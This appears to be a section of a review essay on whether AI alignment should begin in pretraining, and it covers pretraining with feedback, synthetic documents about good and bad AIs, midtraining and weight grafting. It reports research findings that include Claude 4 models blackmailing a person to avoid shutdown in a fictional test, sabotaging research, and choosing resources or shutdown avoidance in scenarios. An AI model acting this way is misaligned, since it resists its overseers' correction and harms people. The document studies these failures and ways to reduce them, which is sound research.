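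Labelling only 15% of the training data, mostly mathematics and code, worked about as well as labelling all of it, with averages of 53.1 and 53.2 respectively. This supports the impression from PaLM 2 that developers need not label everything. It also suggests that which text they label can matter more than how much, at least when the aim is to improve ability. Cui and colleagues think labels on ordinary web pages were less reliable and diluted the benefit.

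The largest models in these experiments had 12 billion parameters and had already been trained on 12 or 18 trillion tokens of unlabelled text. Cui and colleagues then trained them on up to about 34 billion more tokens, with or without labels. For the model already trained on 18 trillion tokens, labels raised the score on one programming test by 10.3 points and lowered it on another by 4.7. Its score on a school mathematics test was 92.1 before this extra training, and fell to 87.5 with labels and 78.3 without. So labels can still help late in a very long training run, but the experiment does not test labelling throughout a run of that length.

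None of this measured alignment. The ratings do not cover toxicity, honesty or willingness to help with harm, and the tests cover knowledge, reasoning and programming. A developer could use the same method with safety ratings, but better mathematics scores are not evidence that the resulting model would behave well.

Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta did aim at safety in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (2026). They used a finished model to judge and rewrite text while a new model trained on it. They split each document into an opening and the next 128 tokens. The new model wrote its own continuations of the opening, and the finished model scored these alongside the original continuation or a rewritten version. Training then made the best-scoring continuation more likely and, in the main experiments, the worst-scoring one less likely. Because harmful openings stayed in the data,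 the new model could learn to continue them safely, which fully filtered text would not have allowed. It also needed no "good" marker after training.

Tan and colleagues mostly applied this to an existing base model with 1.4 billion parameters, in separate runs for quality, safety and factuality. In the quality run, a judge preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's 86.3% of the time. The safety run raised the average safety score from 76.9 to 91.1, and the factuality run raised the factuality score from 42.3 to 57.6. Neither safety nor factuality improved when the model was trained only for the other, so a developer who wants both has to reward both.

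Tan and colleagues also trained models from scratch for safety, which shows more clearly where the gains came from.

| Training from scratch | Safety score | Continuations preferred to the original base model's |
|---|---|---|
| On the original text | 85.2 | 1.3% |
| On rewritten continuations | 96.7 | 1.6% |
| With a judge choosing between a rewrite and the model's own continuation | 97.5 | 32.4% |

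Rewriting alone produced nearly all of the safety gain, while the judge mainly improved writing quality. The safety scores also call for some caution, because a model can score well by writing nonsense. The model trained from scratch on the original text wrote far worse than the existing base model but scored higher on safety (85.2 against 76.9). In another experiment, a model collapsed into writing strings of meaningless words and symbols, which counted as completely safe.

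In the safety experiments, one model judged the text during training and a different one graded the results, which avoids part of the problem with Korbak and colleagues' scorers. In the factuality experiments, the same model did both on most of the tests, but the scores also rose on a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, which needs no judge. A greater uncertainty is whether the gains came from acting early, because the main experiments started from a base model that had already finished pretraining and used a method that developers normally use in post-training.

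These experiments answer some of the agenda's questions about PHF. It can work with feedback that has more than two levels, consists of written comments, or covers only part of the data. Anwar and colleagues had also suggested using preference-based finetuning methods during pretraining, and Tan and colleagues showed that this can work in a small model. But Cui and colleagues combined their five ratings into a single label, so they did not test the agenda's example of separate scores for helpfulness and harmlessness. It is also unclear how the effects on safety change with model size. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) still describes the precise scaling of safety measures in pretraining as unknown.

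These experiments also did not use direct human judgements of the pretraining text. People might have disagreed about how to score it. In his thesis, Korbak warns that a single score may not capture the variety of human preferences, and cites two studies in which people comparing model outputs agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. An automatic scorer applies one standard consistently, but someone still has to choose that standard, and the model then learns it from every labelled document.

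## Whether alignment must begin in pretraining or can wait

The third response to section 3.1 is to add text to the pretraining data about how an AI system should behave. Language models write most of this text, as stories, articles and essays known as synthetic documents. The documents are meant to shape the model's dispositions, which filters for harmful content largely do not address. A developer can mix them in from the start of pretraining or add them at the end.

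Supporters of an early start argue that what a model learns first is the most deeply ingrained, and that post-training only selects and refines a character the model already learned from its pretraining text. Others think well-chosen later training is enough. It costs less, and a developer who finds a mistake can fix it without repeating pretraining.

### Why early training might leave a deeper mark

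Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, give a mathematical argument for the first view. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it, since likely tokens need only short codes. They therefore treat training as one model of limited size compressing several datasets at once. Suppose it has learned from a large pretraining dataset, D₁, and a small alignment dataset, D₂, and a little new data then disturbs it. Roughly,

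$$|\mathcal{D}_1|\cdot\Delta_1 \;\approx\; |\mathcal{D}_2|\cdot\Delta_2$$

where the bars give the size of each dataset and Δ is how far the model's probabilities move away from that dataset. If the pretraining dataset is 1,000 times larger, the model loses its fit to the alignment data about 1,000 times as fast. Ji and colleagues call this elasticity, by analogy with a stiff spring and a soft spring joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the soft one much further.

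Ji and colleagues finetuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe answers started out safer but deteriorated faster before levelling off. The effect was stronger in larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in models with more pretraining. But unsafe answers teach unsafe behaviour directly, so a rapid decline does not by itself show elasticity, the tendency of a model to return to its pretrained behaviour. Ji and colleagues did not test elasticity across a full training run.

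The derivation is weaker support for an early start than it seems, because it treats the datasets as one combined body of text in which size matters but not order. By this reasoning, a developer could also make alignment last by using much more alignment data at the end. A small pilot in Canale's *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) also gives some reason to doubt that correction becomes unmanageable in larger models. Across models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the computing power needed to correct risky stated dispositions grew as model size to the power 0.48. A model ten times larger therefore needed about three times as much, although growth was steeper among the largest models.

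Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, give a different reason to care about pretraining text. To predict stories, speeches and forum posts, a model has to learn how different kinds of people and fictional characters behave. On their account, post-training refines one of these characters, the Assistant, and users mostly interact with it. Each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If the Assistant puts security flaws in code when the user didn't ask for them, it is probably malicious or careless, so training on such examples can make a model behave badly in unrelated settings. The same code doesn't suggest either trait if the user asked for the flaws.

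The Assistant is an AI, so the model may draw on the AIs in its training data, including HAL 9000 and the Terminator. When the researchers began Claude Opus 4's response with a thought about hiding its secret goal, the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in writing about AI takeover, and the researchers find it extremely implausible that post-training rewarded such a plan.

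Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories about admirable AIs, either in pretraining or in a separate midtraining stage. They also think post-training can have a large effect, since a narrow set of examples can change the model's whole character. They expect that much larger post-training runs could teach behaviour that no character learned in pretraining explains, but they had not noticed their account becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

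### Stories about good and bad AIs

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues directly tested whether text about AI changes how a model behaves. They pretrained four models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens each, then midtrained them on 50 billion tokens. One model was trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered with a blocklist to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% synthetic documents about AIs facing high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

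The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. The misaligned action always offered something useful, such as more resources or a way to avoid being shut down. The synthetic documents described scenarios similar to those in the questions drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote no documents for the questions drawn from a textbook.

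| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AIs added | 9% | 6% |

Chen and colleagues had suggested that removing text about scheming AIs might make models less inclined to scheme, and the second row supports this. But adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The good documents often showed an AI considering the harmful action and explaining why it chose otherwise, and a model trained without any text about AI gets no such examples. The training data included about 2,800 aligned documents on scenarios similar to each article question, so the first column partly measures how well the model learned the expected answer. The textbook column is better evidence of a general change, though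 its questions have the same two-choice format and cover related risks.

All four models then received the same post-training. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about aligned AIs. This comparison favors pretraining because the safety examples in post-training mostly concerned toxic content and dangerous requests, while the test questions concerned deception and power-seeking. Post-training aimed at the same risks might have closed much of the gap.

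After post-training, the model trained on text about misaligned AIs made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to correct, as in the experiment with 4chan text. When they added misaligned documents late, the harmful effect lasted through post-training.

Adding the aligned documents late captured most of the benefit. In a separate comparison of timing, a model trained on them throughout made misaligned choices 13.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 15.2% for one trained on them only in an extra stage at the very end, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. Late insertion also reduced ability less. The average score on seven general tests was 49% for the ordinary model, 47% with late insertion and 45% with documents throughout. On an easy science test, the model with documents throughout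 scored 74%, down from 85%, while the models with late insertion scored 83%.

These models never had to carry out a plan or use a tool, and their post-training included no reinforcement learning. Each version was also trained only once, so chance may explain some of the smaller differences. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives a stronger reason for caution. It used the misaligned documents from this experiment in midtraining and found that alignment worsened in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning. In more realistic tests of chat and agents, a model trained on the aligned documents scored about the same as one trained on the misaligned documents.

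### What Anthropic changed in Claude

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) examines a failure in models that had already been through extensive post-training. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model working as an agent in a fictional organisation learns from emails that the person about to shut it down is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes used the affair to blackmail that person.

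The researchers concluded that post-training had mostly failed to prevent such behaviour, rather than rewarding it by accident. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chat, without the tools that an agent uses. In an unfamiliar situation, the model seems to have fallen back on its pretraining prior, meaning the behaviour that its pretraining text made likely for an AI in such a story. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Further reinforcement learning also made an unmodified model better aligned, which would be surprising if post-training had caused the problem.

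The researchers then trained a base model on stories about AIs behaving well and synthetic documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the character and values it wants Claude to have. After a small amount of chat training, the blackmail rate was 19%, compared with 65% without the documents. The stories did not target blackmail, so the model had not simply memorised the right response to the test.

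Another set of experiments used only chat-style finetuning and measured the average rate of misconduct across three tests: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime. Training on about 30 million tokens in which an assistant resisted similar temptations reduced the rate only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens it fell to about 1%. A set of 3 million tokens in which a *user* faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave careful advice did equally well. It also led to better behaviour on a broader assessment than the much larger sets built to resemble the tests.

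Supporters of an early start can point out that the bad behaviour came from the pretraining prior, and that training on documents written like pretraining text reduced it. Supporters of later training can reply that the prior's effects appeared only where safety training had a gap, and that 3 million tokens of ethical advice were enough to fix that. Kutasov and colleagues introduced even the synthetic documents after ordinary pretraining had finished. They never compared this with spreading the same documents through pretraining, so their results cannot settle when alignment must begin.

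Their results do show that the effects of such training can last. Models trained on the constitutional documents kept their advantage through reinforcement learning and improved further. But the reinforcement learning used tasks meant to make the model harmless, so it was unlikely to undo the earlier training. The researchers do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training tasks rewarded cheating.

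Midtraining can also change what a model learns from later examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their specification, a written account of how they should behave, before finetuning them. In a toy example, two models received identical finetuning on a set of cheese preferences. One was first trained on documents that explained these preferences by a concern for affordable goods, and the other on documents that explained them by a fondness for America. The finetuning examples fitted both values, and the earlier documents determined which one each model learned and applied more widely.

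*Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* describes a similar project with Google's Gemini 3 Flash that combined midtraining documents with chat examples. It found that the chat examples instilled positive traits robustly, even in unfamiliar settings.

A method confined to post-training sometimes works better than one that starts earlier. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, used midtraining to teach a model that unsafe behaviour belonged only in a specially marked context. They then finetuned it on dangerous advice inside that context. On broad tests outside the context, its misalignment rate was 0.17, compared with 0.41 for a model without the special midtraining. But adding a prompt during finetuning that asked for dangerous advice worked about as well on the broad tests and better on the advice itself. The midtraining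 method also did not transfer reliably from a 120-billion-parameter model to a smaller and a larger one.

### The same text, early or late

Korbak and colleagues compared early and late feedback, but the models that received feedback early also received more of it. Minder and colleagues removed this difference. They had a language model write short first-person reflections on about 10% of their pretraining documents. Measured in tokens, half of these documents were harmful and half were benign. Each reflection judged the preceding text against a constitution and followed a marker that introduced the assistant.

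One model was trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. Another was trained on them only in midtraining, where they appeared alongside the documents they commented on, but it was not trained to predict those documents a second time. Both models were therefore trained to predict the same tokens, and then received the same post-training.

The results differed by type of test. On moral dilemmas where one choice was risky, the early model led by about 4 percentage points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and by 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. On difficult questions about the constitution, its lead grew from about 7 to 14 points. Against jailbreaks, the late model did as well as the early one or slightly better. A model trained on the reflections both early and late had both advantages, although the larger models with reflections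 in midtraining lost a little general ability.

Further training on chemistry made all the models less aligned, but the early ones kept their lead on the dilemmas and the constitution. They were no better protected against jailbreaks. On one set of direct harmful requests, the success rate rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, depending on the model. Mixing in 5% safety examples brought it back to about 2% for every model.

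This is the best evidence for starting early, but the improvement on risky dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers expressed the same character as the reflections. With ordinary answers, the assistant largely did not adopt the early values. Minder and colleagues call the necessary link persona binding, and they did not test whether it survives reinforcement learning. The improvement also appeared to grow with scale, but they compared only two model sizes, and the larger model was trained on more text.

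Sam and colleagues seem to disagree about starting early. With ordinary text generation, their safest base models began receiving safety data after 20% or 60% of pretraining. Pretraining only on safe text gave the least safe results, which agrees with Maini and colleagues' finding that the safest text alone is not enough. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20% worked best. Starting immediately was best only when the warning markers guided text generation.

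But in this experiment, a model with a late start read only safe text until the safety data began, rather than raw web text that had to be corrected afterwards. After that, it also read rewritten harmful text and examples of refusal. The experiment therefore compares different ways of introducing a model to harm, and is clearer evidence for teaching a model about harm at some point than for waiting to do so. Sam and colleagues argue that timing must matter in its own right because more safety data did not consistently produce safer models, but each change in timing also changed the mixture of text.

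Much of the remaining disagreement may come from differences in what the researchers measured. Sam and colleagues tested whether models would produce harmful text, and Minder and colleagues also found that starting early gave no advantage on that kind of test. Refusing a harmful request may depend on a fairly simple habit, which recent examples can strengthen. Weighing honesty against a patient's access to a drug, as one of the dilemmas requires, draws on values that a model has to apply in unfamiliar situations.

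This does not explain why late documents worked on the dilemmas of Tice and colleagues but late reflections failed on those of Minder and colleagues. A likely reason is that the documents addressed the test more directly. They described AIs making choices very similar to those in the dilemmas, whereas the reflections commented on ordinary web pages. The effects of Anthropic's late documents did carry over to quite different situations, perhaps because the documents described Claude's character and reasoning at length, or because Anthropic's models were more capable. No experiment has yet separated these explanations. Doing so would require training copies of a large model on the same documents, early for one and late for the other, then giving both the same reinforcement learning and testing them as agents.

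### The cost of revising a model's values

Pretraining each of the models in *Alignment Pretraining* took about 20,000 hours on an H100, a processor widely used for AI. A developer who puts values into the pretraining text and later wants to change them must repeat the run, and a leading company's run is far larger. Midtraining avoids most of that computing, but Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* that the developer still has to repeat all of post-training before measuring the effect of a change.

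Researchers often avoid this by training the finished assistant on synthetic documents directly, which can damage it. After such training on documents that had nothing to do with Harry Potter, one model gave a 55% probability that he was real, up from 1%. Nutter and colleagues instead trained the base model on the documents, recorded how its parameters changed, and added the same changes to the finished assistant:

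$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{assistant}} + \left(\theta_{\text{base, after documents}} - \theta_{\text{base}}\right)$$

With this method, called grafting, the probability for Harry Potter was 25%. Grafting needs no new post-training, and it worked on a model with 284 billion parameters. But the intended behaviour was sometimes much weaker than with direct training. On a scale from 0 to 100, it averaged 42.5 in a grafted Llama model and 74.6 in one trained directly, though later training nearly closed the gap. Trying out different documents takes less compute with grafting. However, grafting imitates midtraining, so testing whether values must be present from the first token still requires a full pretraining run.
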